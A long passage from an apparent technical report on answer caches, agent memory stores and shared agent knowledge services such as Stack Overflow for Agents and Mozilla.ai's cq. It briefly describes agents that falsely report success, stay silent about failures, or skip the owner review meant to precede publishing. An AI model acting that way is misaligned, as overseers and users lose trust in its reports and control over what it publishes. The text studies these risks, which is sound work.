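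The same stale rates don't count answers that never suited the question. FreshCache accepts a stored answer at a similarity as low as 0.40 if the names in the two questions match. When Mansoor and colleagues ran each class of question separately, the formula version avoided no searches for fast-changing questions. When all the classes shared a cache, it avoided 98% of searches, even though 26% of the questions were fast-changing. Most of those fast-changing questions must have used links or answers stored for questions in other classes, and the stale rate doesn't show whether those were relevant.

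The neural network also lost its advantage on other data. On EvolvingQA, an outside collection of factual questions, it reused answers for 15.6% of questions, and 29.2% of the reused answers were wrong because they were stale. On DailyQA, which covers sport, finance and current events, it reused almost no answers. The formula version reused answers for 25.1% of DailyQA questions with a 16.3% stale error rate, well above its 10% budget. An operator would have to fit the half-lives to its own sources, and its policy documents probably change much less often than web pages.

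### Why a payment needs a stricter limit

A 10% risk that a stored answer is stale by its age limit is tolerable on a search page, because the reader can check the date on a source or search again. If requests arrive evenly until the age limit, the average risk is about 5%. If a third of changes make the stored answer wrong, fewer than 2% of reused answers are wrong. But if an agent uses the same answers to issue $60 refunds, each reuse saves two cents and has an expected loss of about $1.

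The expected-loss rule allowed only 0.033% extra error for that refund. At that error rate, FreshCache's formula would let the agent reuse a slow-changing answer for about seven minutes and one that changes at a medium rate for 17 seconds. If only a third of changes matter, those times rise to about 22 minutes for the slow-changing answer and 50 seconds for the medium one. For a policy in the company's own database, reading the current version just before acting is simpler and safer.

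An average over many answers also doesn't show how errors cluster after a change. Suppose the company receives 300 requests to pause a subscription each day and changes the limit once a year. If stored answers last 1.6 days, they are out of date for at most 0.4% of the year, but in that time the agent could apply the wrong limit to almost 500 customers in a row. The company would have to find and correct each of those account changes, whereas 500 slightly wrong replies on a search page might be tolerable.

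The half-life formula also assumes that a change is equally likely at any moment, but companies usually know in advance when a policy will change. If a new pause limit takes effect on 1 March, answers about the old limit should expire then, even those stored on 28 February.

### Answers that reach the wrong user

A current answer can still be wrong for the customer who receives it. The site tianpan.co describes two production caches that indexed the reply to "show me my open tickets" only by the question's meaning, so the next person who asked saw the first person's tickets.

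A cached answer can also reach the wrong user. A customer on a free plan might receive analysis that only paying customers may read, or a customer in one country might receive another country's refund terms. Access can also change after the system stores an answer. If Alice shares a document with Bob and later withdraws his access, he may still receive a cached summary of it, even though a fresh search would exclude the document. The system therefore has to remove cached answers based on a document when its permissions change, just as it does when someone edits the document.

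Even caches that don't match queries by meaning can leak data between users. In March 2023, a bug in a caching library showed some ChatGPT users other subscribers' names, email addresses and partial card details, The Express Tribune reported. OpenAI said the bug might have exposed payment information for 1.2% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers active in a nine-hour period, according to IAPP's *OpenAI bug exposed ChatGPT user data* (2023).

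An agent can make a leak of another user's data worse by acting on it. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) warns that an agent may carry another organisation's data into later steps and tool calls. An agent that retrieves the wrong customer's bank details might send a refund to that account, whereas a chatbot would only show the details to a stranger.

### What the lookup must match exactly

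The safest design limits which stored answers a user may receive before searching them by meaning. The system reads the user's identity and permissions from the login, and facts such as country and plan from the account record. It then searches only entries with the same values, so it can't return an answer from outside that group, even one with a similarity of 1.0.

| Exact match on | Possible error without it |
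|---|---|
| Organisation | One company receives another's sales forecast |
| User or permission group | A customer sees someone else's tickets |
| Jurisdiction | The agent applies another country's refund terms |
| Product or plan | A monthly subscriber gets the annual plan's pause limit |
| Policy version | An April customer gets January's limit |
| Prompt and model version | An answer survives after new instructions would have changed it |

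An answer that contains anything personal needs an exact match on the user. Matching the permission group is enough when every member should receive the same answer. tianpan.co also recommends matching the version of the search index, because a new embedding model makes similarity scores against old entries meaningless.

The product may be named only in the user's question, and extracting it from there is less reliable than reading it from an account record. FreshCache rejects a match if either question contains a name that the other lacks. Mansoor and colleagues tested this filter on 20 misleading pairs, all of which a similarity check alone would have accepted. It blocked 15, including "iPhone 16 price?" and "iPhone 16 Pro price?", which had a similarity score of 0.95. It accepted the other five because the software failed to recognise names in unusual phrasings. One of those pairs was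 "Who did King Oedipus marry?" and "Which Beatle produced Life of Brian?", which scored 0.948. Five errors in 20 is too many when an error could give a customer the wrong refund. If the agent can't identify the product with confidence, it should ask the customer or treat the request as a cache miss.

Vendors differ in whether they require different users' cached answers to be kept separate. Microsoft makes this optional on Azure. Its example separates entries by the caller's subscription to the service, which may not be enough if a company uses one subscription for all its customers. Model Context Protocol requires servers to label each cacheable result "public" or "private", and forbids sharing private results between users with different access rights. McCaffrey explains that the label is required because no default would be safe for older servers. According to Model Context Protocol's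 *Caching* guide, the standard's PHP toolkit treats every result as private and already expired by default, so a developer has to choose to share anything.

A label protects data only if every route to that data enforces it. Margalit and colleagues gave agents in different teams records that other teams were not supposed to see. MemClaw kept organisations apart, but its search returned another team's record in 72 of 164 attempts. Another test found no such leaks in 80 attempts, so the rate evidently depends on the test. Agents could also fetch another team's record directly if they knew its identifier, because that route checked only the organisation. The company fixed the direct route a day after the measurements, and it then refused all 36 forbidden requests. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025) recommends that every component, including the cache, check the user's access token before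 returning data.

Separating caches reduces the savings from reuse. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) points out that giving each user a separate cache usually lowers the hit rate and makes the system store near-identical answers many times. Suppose customers ask the same question 600 times a month. With one shared cache, up to 599 of those requests could be hits. If the operator splits the cache by 20 organisations, 5 permission groups and 3 jurisdictions, there are 300 separate caches. If traffic is even, each cache gets two requests, the first of which must miss, so at most 300 of the 600 can be hits.

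The operator can recover some of that loss by separating entries only by the fields that affect the answer. An explanation of how two types of screen differ can be the same for everyone, while a pause limit might depend on country, plan and policy version but not on the individual customer. Someone who knows the policy should decide which fields matter for each kind of answer. Until then, keeping answers private takes a few extra model calls, which is better than learning from a complaint that two customers had different terms.

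## Choosing what enters the store

Expiry times and scope limits protect answers that were correct when stored. But GPTCache stores whatever the model writes after a cache miss, and some agents keep a record of every task they finish, right or wrong. A wrong record in an agent's memory can do more harm than a wrong chatbot reply to one customer, because the agent uses old records as examples. If it gives a customer a three-month pause when the limit is one month, it may retrieve that case when the next customer asks, allow three months again and store a second record of the same mistake.

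### How mistakes spread

*How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in three agents. One writes programs that answer clinicians' questions from hospital records, one plans the next three seconds of a self-driving car's path, and one identifies attacks on networks of smart devices. Each agent started with 100–180 example records, worked through 1,200–2,392 tasks, and retrieved one to four similar records for each task. The researchers compared four rules for adding new records. The table gives the share of tasks each agent got right.

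| What the store admits | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Everything | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Records that a model approves | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Records that match the correct answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

The last rule simulates a strict human reviewer. A program compared each result with the known answer, so a real reviewer would probably do somewhat worse. The hospital and driving agents did worse when they stored everything than when they added nothing.

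In the hospital test, the model's "approval" was only the agent's own signal that it had finished. The store gained about 1,780 records this way, but the agent got only about 750 tasks right, so more than half of the new records must have been wrong. The agent was still much more accurate than with the fixed store, perhaps because a program that runs to the end shows how to query the database even if its answer is wrong. Such a store can help an agent write new answers, but returning its stored answers directly would be reckless. On the driving task, where a separate model judged each path, the agent did worse than with the fixed store.

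The more closely a new task resembled a retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. To measure the effect of stored mistakes, Xiong and colleagues reran the driving test with the same retrieved examples but put the correct path into each one. The ordinary agent fell further and further behind the corrected version when the store admitted everything or relied on the model's approval, but it caught up under the strict rule.

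They also tried deleting records that the agent had used at least five times with poor average results. When those results were scored against known answers, accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When the model scored them, accuracy on network attacks fell from 60.7% to 53.1%. A poor judge can therefore let bad records in and later delete good ones. With a reliable judge, a store can be much smaller. A stricter clean-up that also considered how often the agent retrieved each record left 248 hospital records instead of 1,012, and accuracy was 42.9%.

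Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, although the driving agent showed similar trends with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Current models make fewer mistakes, so an agent has fewer to copy, but in work from 2026, newer models could still perform worse because of what they had stored.

### Lessons that return after deletion

Many agents store lessons as well as records. Suppose a support agent concludes from its cases that every damaged item qualifies for express replacement, although the company limits this to items reported within seven days. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how such a rule could come back after someone deletes it:

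1. The agent follows the faulty rule and stores records of what it did.
2. An engineer finds the rule and deletes it.
3. The agent later looks for patterns in its records, which now include dozens of late claims that ended in express replacement.
4. It derives the same rule again.

They call this error reproduction. Deleting a rule doesn't change the records the agent made while following it, or any other rules the agent derived from those records.

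The Anti-Persistence method stores the agent's actions and the outcome of each task, but not the lessons drawn from them. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar records, usually up to five. It either reads them as they are or has a model turn them into advice for that task only, which may be a pattern to copy, a plan or a list of mistakes to avoid. A selector chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for those that need the extra model call.

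Wang and colleagues tested this in text simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks and then attempted new tasks with its store frozen. The table shows the final success rates in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Task | Records, temporary lessons | Records only | Stored lessons only | Records and stored lessons |
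|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | Household | 54.7 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 |
| | Shopping | 46.3 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 |
| | Science | 30.6 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | Household | 96.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 |
| | Shopping | 54.0 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 |
| | Science | 52.6 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Household | 97.3 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 |
| | Shopping | 53.3 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 |
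| | Science | 54.1 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 |

Temporary lessons came first in seven of the nine settings, in a comparison that also included four other published methods. Both exceptions involved Gemma. Keeping records and lessons together did better on science, and Reflexion, in which an agent writes notes on its failures, scored 98.0% on household tasks. Temporary lessons averaged about 9.3 model calls per task, against 9.5–10.2 for the other three designs in the table.

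A more direct comparison changed only whether the system kept or discarded the advice. Discarding it raised success in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. Pruning seems less effective. AutoRefine, which deletes its lowest-scoring lessons every second round, averaged about 47%, slightly below the 49% for keeping all lessons. However, AutoRefine also differs in other ways.

There is less evidence that error reproduction explains these results. In most of six settings, lessons that descended from a suspect lesson were more often suspect. But "suspect" meant only that tasks using the lesson succeeded less often. An agent may retrieve some lessons mainly for hard tasks, so a sound lesson could be labeled suspect. Errors can also still reproduce under Anti-Persistence, because bad temporary advice shapes the records that the agent keeps.

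Discarding lessons can also lower an agent's success rate. On 30 tasks in another benchmark, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded on 23% without lessons, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. Correct lessons are therefore worth keeping if somebody can identify them. Staff also have no stable text to review when advice is temporary, since the agent may write something different for the next customer.

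### Using a model as gatekeeper

*Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes scoring each candidate entry on qualities such as reliability, redundancy and recency before storing it. Zhang and Li (2026), in *ConsistencyGate*, object that scores for usefulness can't detect a factual error. For example, the false statement "Alice graduated in 2015" is as relevant and recent as the correct statement that she graduated in 2012. Their gatekeeper instead prompts a model five times to rate how strongly the source supports the candidate, from 0 to 1, and admits it if the average is at least 0.7.

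In tests of the gatekeeper, half of the candidate facts in each set had one wrong detail. On simple synthetic texts, only 1.2% of the facts it admitted were wrong. On two sets of real conversations, the figures were 34.1% and 36.7%. In the first of these two sets, the gatekeeper also rejected 42% of the correct facts, mostly because people had implied them over several turns.

These figures imply that the gatekeeper admitted about 30% of the false facts in the first set and 54% in the second. Few real stores would receive as many false candidates as true ones. If 5% of candidates were false, a gatekeeper with the first set's rates would cut the share of false entries to about 2.7%. Stronger models did better, but the method can only check whether a fact agrees with its source. If the source is an outdated policy page, the gatekeeper will admit the outdated limit.

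Lessons that pass a capable model's screening evidently aren't always useful for the next task. In a shopping test by Wang and colleagues, screening new lessons with GPT-5.5 raised a lesson-storing agent's success rate from 38.7% to 46.0%. But adding the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. This evidence is weak because Wang and colleagues give no estimate of chance variation for the test.

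Storing unchecked answers can also work well when the system mostly repeats them. In *MemBoost* (Köster, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a small model either answers from a store or asks a stronger model, whose answer it may then save. On 5,000 requests drawn from 768 exam questions, one small model with the store scored 76.7–87.4%, against 76.4–85.0% for the strong model alone. Because the same questions kept returning, errors had little chance to spread to new ones. The small lead may be due to chance, since a single question probably made up about a third of the most repetitive set of requests. Between 13% and 23% of the answers were still wrong, which would be unacceptable for decisions about refunds.

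### Answers that people approve in advance

Staff can also write and check answers before any customer asks. AWS calls its version a verified semantic cache. According to the company's full walkthrough, which a University of Hong Kong website reposted, the live agent can read this store but not add to it. Staff keep question-and-answer pairs in separate files, and a scheduled job copies them into the store. In the walkthrough, AWS recommends including common questions, recent changes that other documents may not yet cover, and subjects that need an exact answer, such as prices and compliance.

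Its tests show how the three score bands work. The store held an approved answer about a feature announced at re:Invent, Amazon's annual conference.

| Question | Similarity | Treatment | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "What were some new features announced for Bedrock Agents during reinvent 2024?" | 0.92 | Above 80%: return the approved answer | Correct | 0.4 s |
| "What are the newest features for Bedrock Agents?" | 0.64 | 60–80%: give it to the model as a hint | Correct | 12.8 s |
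| "Tell me about a new feature for Amazon Bedrock Agents" | 0.53 | Below 60%: ignore it | The model had no specific information | 13.6 s |

An approved answer can be safer than a fresh one, but approval can't make up for loose matching. Suppose a model's fresh answers about refund terms are wrong 2% of the time, approved answers are wrong 0.1% of the time, and another 0.5% of matches return an approved answer that doesn't fit the question. Stored answers are then wrong 0.6% of the time, and using them instead of fresh ones lowers the expected loss on a $60 refund by 84 cents. If mismatches rise to 3%, using stored answers raises the expected loss by 66 cents, even though the approved answers are just as accurate as before. A threshold of 0.80 let many mismatches through in Xin and Abouelseoud's tests, so an operator shouldn't copy AWS's 80% band for an agent that issues refunds.

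The approval covers only the question that the reviewer saw. In another AWS example, "When is re:Invent happening this year?" has a similarity of 85% to a question about the 2024 conference and is answered with the approved dates, 2–6 December 2024. A customer who asked the same question in 2025 would probably have received the 2024 dates too, because the similarity score would have been the same. Approving an explanation also doesn't authorise an action. An employee who approves instructions for pausing a subscription hasn't decided to pause a particular customer's subscription.

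A curated store also has limited coverage. The second and third questions in the table are nearly the same, but only one was close enough to benefit from the approved answer. In the Krites simulation, too, few requests matched a reviewed answer directly. Upkeep can also cost more than reuse saves. If checking an answer costs a dollar and each reuse saves two cents, rechecking 500 answers a month costs as much as 25,000 reuses save. AWS recommends including recent changes, which need the most frequent checks. A curated store is therefore easiest to justify for a small number of common questions where mistakes are expensive.

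### An admission procedure

An operator can combine these approaches by letting an agent propose entries but keeping them out of use until there is evidence that they are right.

The first step is to record each entry's provenance. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends that memory entries carry their lineage, validity, level of trust and later uses. For an entry about pausing a subscription, the record might look like this:

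| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Exact wording | "Monthly subscribers can pause for up to one month" |
| Author | The model and prompt version, or a member of staff |
| Sources | Pause policy, version 7, read on 4 March |
| Derived from | Case records 118, 204 and 260 |
| Approval | Who checked it, when, and for which question |
| Scope and validity | Monthly plan, UK, from 1 March |
| Uses | Every task in which the agent retrieved it |

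Provenance doesn't show that a record is true or still valid. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system for agents that work together, gives the example of a booking confirmation that remains authentic after somebody cancels the booking. The system therefore needs a separate link to the cancellation.

The wording should also keep any doubt in the original. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two commercial memory products conversations that mentioned Alice's promotion to administrator, but not the later conversation in which she lost that role. Both products stored the promotion as a plain fact, and an agent that relied on it wrongly granted 69–75% of her access requests. In separate tests, changing "Alice's clearance is admin" to "Alice is probably an admin" cut wrongful approvals from 81% to between 0% and 40%, depending on the model.

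The second step is to quarantine new entries in a separate store that the acting agent can't search, because a warning label doesn't reliably stop an agent from using what it reads. When Kwon labelled false entries "unverified", agents still wrongly granted 28–52% of requests. A stronger instruction to distrust memory made them refer every case to a person, even when the entry was right. In *What to Admit and How to Present*, Liu and Ding (2026) tested stored claims that contradicted the evidence in front of a model. The claims misled the model in 82–85% of cases when it could see them, whichever labelling or sorting method Liu and Ding used, and in none when it had no memory to read.

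The third step is to collect outcome evidence. While an entry is in quarantine, the agent handles requests without it, and a separate program records what the agent would have done with it. Staff or the system of record can then show whether that action would have been right. The agent's own report that it finished a task isn't enough, as the hospital test showed. A lack of complaints isn't enough either, because a customer who gets three months instead of one has no reason to complain. The quarantine must also last long enough for mistakes to appear, since a customer whose subscription the agent wrongly cancelled may not notice until the next payment fails to go out.

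Quarantine can catch bad entries but can't prove that a single entry is safe enough for expensive actions. Even after 30 outcomes without an error, an entry's true error rate could still be about 10%. An entry that would guide $60 refunds therefore needs a person's approval and a check against a second source each time the agent uses it. In Kwon's tests, three models that could compare a false memory with a reliable staff directory made no wrongful approvals and still granted legitimate requests.

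The last step is to release the entry only for the scope and kind of action that the evidence covers, and to keep recording its results.

### Removing a bad entry and what came from it

If a faulty rule does get through, the "derived from" and "uses" fields let the operator trace its effects:

1. Stop all agents from retrieving the rule.
2. Find every answer, summary or lesson derived from it, and every task in which an agent had it in view.
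3. Withhold those entries and case records too, then recheck them. Some will owe nothing to the rule.
4. Correct the affected customers' accounts.
5. Derive any replacement lesson from the records that remain.
6. Ask ordinary questions about the subject and confirm that the old rule doesn't return.

The second step works only if each case record keeps the identifiers of the lessons shown to the agent, even after someone deletes those lessons. Wang and colleagues define such links to study error reproduction. The company could use the links to find the dozens of late claims that received express replacements and exclude them from the next search for patterns.

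Marking an entry as withdrawn may not remove it from use. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) gave five memory systems an old policy and its replacement. Two systems returned both policies and ranked the old one higher in every scenario, and agents using those systems chose the unsafe action over 40% of the time. In one of the two, this happened only after the researchers overrode a default setting that hides expired entries. Shen and colleagues recommend that a program check validity each time an agent reads a record and withhold revoked entries before the agent sees them.

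Deleted values can also resurface through old transcripts. In tests reported in *LEDGER* (2026), a system that gave the model its full history exposed deleted values in 46 probes, and one that searched transcripts did so in 39. The proposed system, LEDGER, exposed none. Erasing everything would also be a mistake, because the company may need to explain what information its agent was using last month. *MemLineage* (2026) describes a log that records each deletion instead of erasing the history. It also treats an entry as untrusted if it was derived from an untrusted one and the estimated link between them is strong enough.

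The main weakness is that links between entries and their sources may be missing. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that 153 of 435 works dealt with provenance, but mostly through fixed logs that don't support removing derived entries. Links are most likely to be lost when an agent condenses many records into a summary. *LMLineage* (2026) presents a tool that estimates how much of each sentence came from each source, such as 72% from a user's request and 28% from the model's own knowledge, but its quantitative evaluation is still under way. If the links are incomplete, the operator can restore a copy of the store from before the bad entry arrived and check later records before readmitting them.

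## Using answers written by the public or by other agents

An operator with its own store of answers can record where each entry came from and who approved it. But when its agent takes an answer from a public forum, the operator usually has only a username, a date and a score, and many systems ignore even those. In *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, a review of retrieval research, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) note that most methods assume outside sources are reliable and don't verify them. They also cite tests in which models relied heavily on retrieved text whether it was right or wrong.

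### What votes and reputation measure

On Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Authors earn reputation points, mostly from votes on their posts. Services for agents add reports from those who have tried an answer.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Vote | A reader's opinion of the answer | Whether the reader tried it |
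| Acceptance mark | The asker's view that it solved their problem | Whether it works elsewhere, or still works |
| Reputation | The author's record across many posts | Whether this answer is right |
| Report of use | What one user or agent saw after trying it | Harm that nobody looked for |

Votes and acceptance marks also build up over time and don't expire, so an old answer can outrank a newer, better one.

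Studies of human answers from before ChatGPT found that popularity was a poor guide to security. Chen, Fischer and colleagues examined 1,429 Stack Overflow answers about security in Java in *How Reliable Is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (2019) and judged 644 (45%) insecure. The insecure answers had an average score of 14, compared with 5 for the secure ones. Even among answers by users whose reputation was high enough for the site to call them "trusted", 34% were insecure. The sample covered one difficult subject, so these rates don't apply to the whole site.

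Insecure code from the site also reached finished products. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) scanned 1.3 million Android apps and found security-related code from Stack Overflow in 15.4% of them. Of the apps containing this code, 97.9% had at least one insecure snippet.

Answers can also be out of date. *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) examined answers that readers had called obsolete. More than half were probably already obsolete when posted, and authors or editors later updated only about a fifth of the answers studied.

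Fewer people may now notice such errors. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) quotes the company's own survey, in which 64% of developers said they visited the site less often for simple questions. Some developers go there to check AI-written answers, though.

### Stack Overflow for Agents

In June 2026 the company launched a test version of a separate service, Stack Overflow for Agents. Stack Overflow explains the purpose with an example. An agent in San Francisco spends 20 minutes working around a change in some software, unaware that an agent in London solved the same problem five minutes earlier. The service is meant to let the first agent find the second one's solution:

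1. An agent searches the service before it tackles a difficult problem.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem itself, it drafts a post. The post may be a question, a "TIL" (today I learned) about a particular fix, or a "Blueprint", which is a design for a whole kind of system.
3. The agent shows the draft to its owner for review before publishing it.
4. Other agents try the advice and report whether it worked as written, worked with changes or did not work. They can also describe the conditions and what they changed.
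5. The service turns votes and reports into a trust score. Reports count for more than votes, according to goncalovelosa, in *Stack Overflow Built a Platform for AI Agents*, a blog post.

Agents earn reputation by verifying other agents' posts, and each agent belongs to a person's Stack Overflow account. An owner can't build an agent's reputation by having it confirm its own posts.

Stack Overflow's instructions for agents describe posts as untrusted reference material and reputation as context, not proof. In a later version, Stack Overflow (2026) counts a score of +60 or more as trusted but adds that trust is "not a guarantee". It also advises agents to use stale or little-tested posts if those fit the problem better. This is sensible for finding ideas, but an agent about to change a live system needs a stricter rule.

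The owner's review in step 3 may also be weaker than it sounds. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* describes approval as a requirement, but Stack Overflow's launch post describes it as an instruction in a file that the agent reads. An agent can misread an instruction, and one early post on the service warned that an agent asked to "present N candidates" may publish N items instead.

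In its first days, the service gave agents little evidence for judging its posts. *All posts*, its front page on about 13 June, showed 172 agents, 144 posts and 61 votes. None of the 20 newest posts had a score above 2, and 13 of them came from a single agent that had since been deleted. That agent's owner had a reputation of about 30,000. An agent reading those 13 posts would have had almost nothing but the owner's reputation to judge them by, though the deletion doesn't mean that they were wrong.

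EconoTimes' *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (2026) reported in October that agents were joining the service at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin, but gave no totals. Stack Overflow still called the service a beta at the end of that month. On 2 December, Alex Lato, the company's vice-president of product, discussed the service's trust scores and a private version for companies on the PHP Architect podcast episode *My AI Agent Posts to Stack Overflow Now, with Alex Lato*.

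Many of the site's human users disliked the idea. When goncalovelosa wrote in June, the announcement on the company's discussion forum had a score of minus 48, and all 12 replies were critical. One pointed out that Stack Overflow's terms banned AI agents. If experienced programmers stay away, agents will mostly be checking one another's answers.

### Mozilla.ai's cq

Wilson (2026), in *Shared Agent Knowledge Commons*, set out a similar project in March, called cq, for Mozilla.ai, a company founded by the maker of the Firefox browser. cq keeps short entries in three tiers. An agent's own discoveries go into a local store. A company can promote the useful ones to a store shared by all its agents, and some of those can move to a public "commons" after reviewers remove company details. Individuals can also nominate their own entries for the commons directly. A person must approve every entry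 before it becomes public.

According to Wilson, a reviewer can judge whether an entry looks correct, safe and generally useful, but can't recreate the conditions in which the agent made its observation. Approval therefore gives the entry legitimacy but doesn't verify it.

Each entry has a confidence score, which rises when other agents confirm the entry and starts to fall after 90 days without a new confirmation. That delay is long for an agent acting on its own, because if a payment company changes its software the day after a confirmation, the old advice can keep its full score for almost three months unless someone flags or replaces it.

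The entries also list the programming languages and environments they concern, but cq uses this information to rank results, not to exclude any. An agent writing Python can therefore receive advice recorded for TypeScript. Such advice will often apply to Python too, as when it describes how a payment service reports errors, but the agent still has to check whether it does.

By about June, Mozilla.ai had opened a hosted version. According to *cq exchange*, the company's announcement, the project had more than 1,100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub. However, Mozilla.ai was filling the commons itself, and outsiders could not yet nominate entries. Wilson's proposal includes an invented example of an entry confirmed by 847 agents at 312 organisations. Neither *cq exchange* nor Stack Overflow's launch post gives an error rate for published answers.

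### Why ten confirmations may count as two

Both services treat an answer as more trustworthy when more agents confirm it. This is justified only if the agents don't all make the same mistakes.

Suppose that n agents each report on an answer, that every report is equally noisy, with variance σ², and that ρ is the correlation between any two of them. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

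The average of m independent reports would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reports that the n correlated ones are worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Kohli used this formula for panels of models. With ρ = 0.5, ten confirmations count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent ones. The total cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many agents confirm the answer.

| Confirmations | Worth if ρ = 0.25 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 |
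|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 2.0 |
| 800 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The value of 0.25 is the average correlation Gorbett and colleagues found for models' written answers. They measured judgments about facts, so this value is only a rough guide for reports about whether a fix worked.

A simple model shows what this means for a bad answer. Suppose each agent has a 20% chance of wrongly confirming it. If the agents err independently, the chance that ten out of ten confirm it is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. Now suppose that half the time all the agents reach the same verdict, because they share a blind spot, and the rest of the time they judge independently. The correlation is then 0.5, and the chance of ten wrong confirmations is

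0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2¹⁰ ≈ 0.10

All ten agents would confirm 10% of bad answers. With only two agents, the figure is 12%, so the last eight confirmations add very little evidence that an answer is correct.

An agent can also report a success that didn't happen, as goncalovelosa points out. It has read the post before judging the result, and models tend to agree with what they retrieve. Agents whose attempts fail may move on without reporting it. Suppose a fix works for 60 agents out of 100, all 60 report it, and only one in eight of the others reports a failure. The post then shows 60 successes and 5 failures, a 92% success rate for a fix that works 60% of the time.

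### Confirmations from different places

The designers respond by asking for confirmations from a variety of organisations. Wilson counts confirmations separately from the organisations behind them, and argues that three agents from three independent organisations may be better evidence than 800 agents from two. Agents at one company often share a model, instructions and software versions, so an unusual setup could make a bad fix look good to all of them.

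Whether three really beats 800 depends on how alike the agents are. Suppose the organisations are fully independent, and 400 agents at each of two companies have a correlation of r with their colleagues. Their reports are worth

800 / (1 + 399r)

This falls below 3 only when r is above about 0.67. That seems possible for near-identical agents, but it isn't a safe assumption for every company.

Different organisations may also use the same model. Gorbett and colleagues found correlations of 0.36 within a model family and 0.26 across families. At those levels, ten confirmations are worth 2.4 independent ones if all the agents use one family and 3.0 if each uses a different family, so mixing families helps a little. Counting accounts doesn't help, because one person can register many agents. Lato said in Techstrong TV's interview *Verified Knowledge for AI Coding Agents* that she already had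 a dozen on the service herself.

Shared stores could even increase the correlation. Wilson lists an open risk that agents will converge on the same practices and stop trying alternatives. Many agents would then adopt a mistake from a popular entry as part of their own practice, and they would be less likely to notice the same mistake in someone else's post.

Reports that describe the conditions under which a fix worked or failed are more useful than a larger count of confirmations. An agent running version 6 that reads "Worked on version 5 after I changed the timeout; failed on version 6" has reason to look elsewhere, even if 50 other agents have confirmed the fix. Stack Overflow for Agents collects this kind of detail. Its value depends on agents recording the conditions that matter, and they may not know which ones do.

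### Running a borrowed fix

Code suits this kind of sharing best because an agent can often test it without consequences. Programs are easy to copy, failures usually appear within minutes, and the operator can restore the old version. Strangers' opinions then matter much less because the agent has evidence from its own system.

Knowing where code came from does not replace testing it. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* argues that a "skill", a package of instructions and code that an agent loads, remains untrusted code until someone has verified it, even if it carries a valid signature. Without that verification, a person has to approve every irreversible step, and when there are many, people soon approve them without looking.

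A careful test of a borrowed fix might go like this:

1. **Read the code.** Stack Overflow tells agents not to run commands that they haven't understood, and not to decode and execute scrambled text from a post.
2. **Make a disposable copy of the system.** Give it invented customer data, no passwords and no connection to the real payment service. The passwords matter even with an honest post. One agent on Stack Overflow for Agents reported that agents writing workaround scripts copy passwords and keys into them, where they stay on the disk.
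3. **Reproduce the fault.** If the error doesn't occur in the copy, its absence after the fix proves nothing.
4. **Apply the fix and rerun all the existing tests**, since a change that cures one fault may cause another.
5. **Test what should still fail.** This step is easy to forget.
6. **Compare the system before and after**, and look for changes to permissions, security settings or other software that the fault doesn't explain.

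The fifth step deals with insecure answers of the kind programmers have long copied from forums. Suppose a refund program can't connect to the payment service because of a problem with the service's security certificate, the file that proves its identity. A post suggests turning off the certificate check. With the check off, the program connects, every ordinary test passes, and ten agents truthfully report that the fix worked as written. But the program will now also connect to an impostor. A test that presents a false certificate, and passes only if the program rejects it, would catch the problem.

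A test also can't show whether an agent ought to do something. Another post from June explains why websites' defences block certain automated requests and offers ways around them. An agent can easily confirm that such a method works, but a person should decide whether the agent's operator has any right to use it.

### Advice that nobody can try out first

An agent cannot test a dose of medicine on a copy of the patient first. The effects may take days to appear, may be irreversible, and depend on the person's age, weight, kidney function and other drugs. Twenty posts reporting that a dose suited their writers do not show that it is safe for someone with kidney disease, and people it seriously harmed may never have posted.

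Errors in tax advice are harder to notice. A person who claims a deduction and hears nothing may conclude that it was allowed, when the tax authority hasn't checked it. Hundreds of people could confirm the advice in good faith and all receive a bill several years later. The rules also vary with the country, the year and the taxpayer's circumstances.

A program can check the arithmetic in such an answer, such as a dose per kilogram multiplied by a patient's weight or the total of a list of deductions. But it can't test whether the dose or the deductions were right for that person, which is usually the part the forum answer supplied.

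### An AI-written answer on Meta's internal forum

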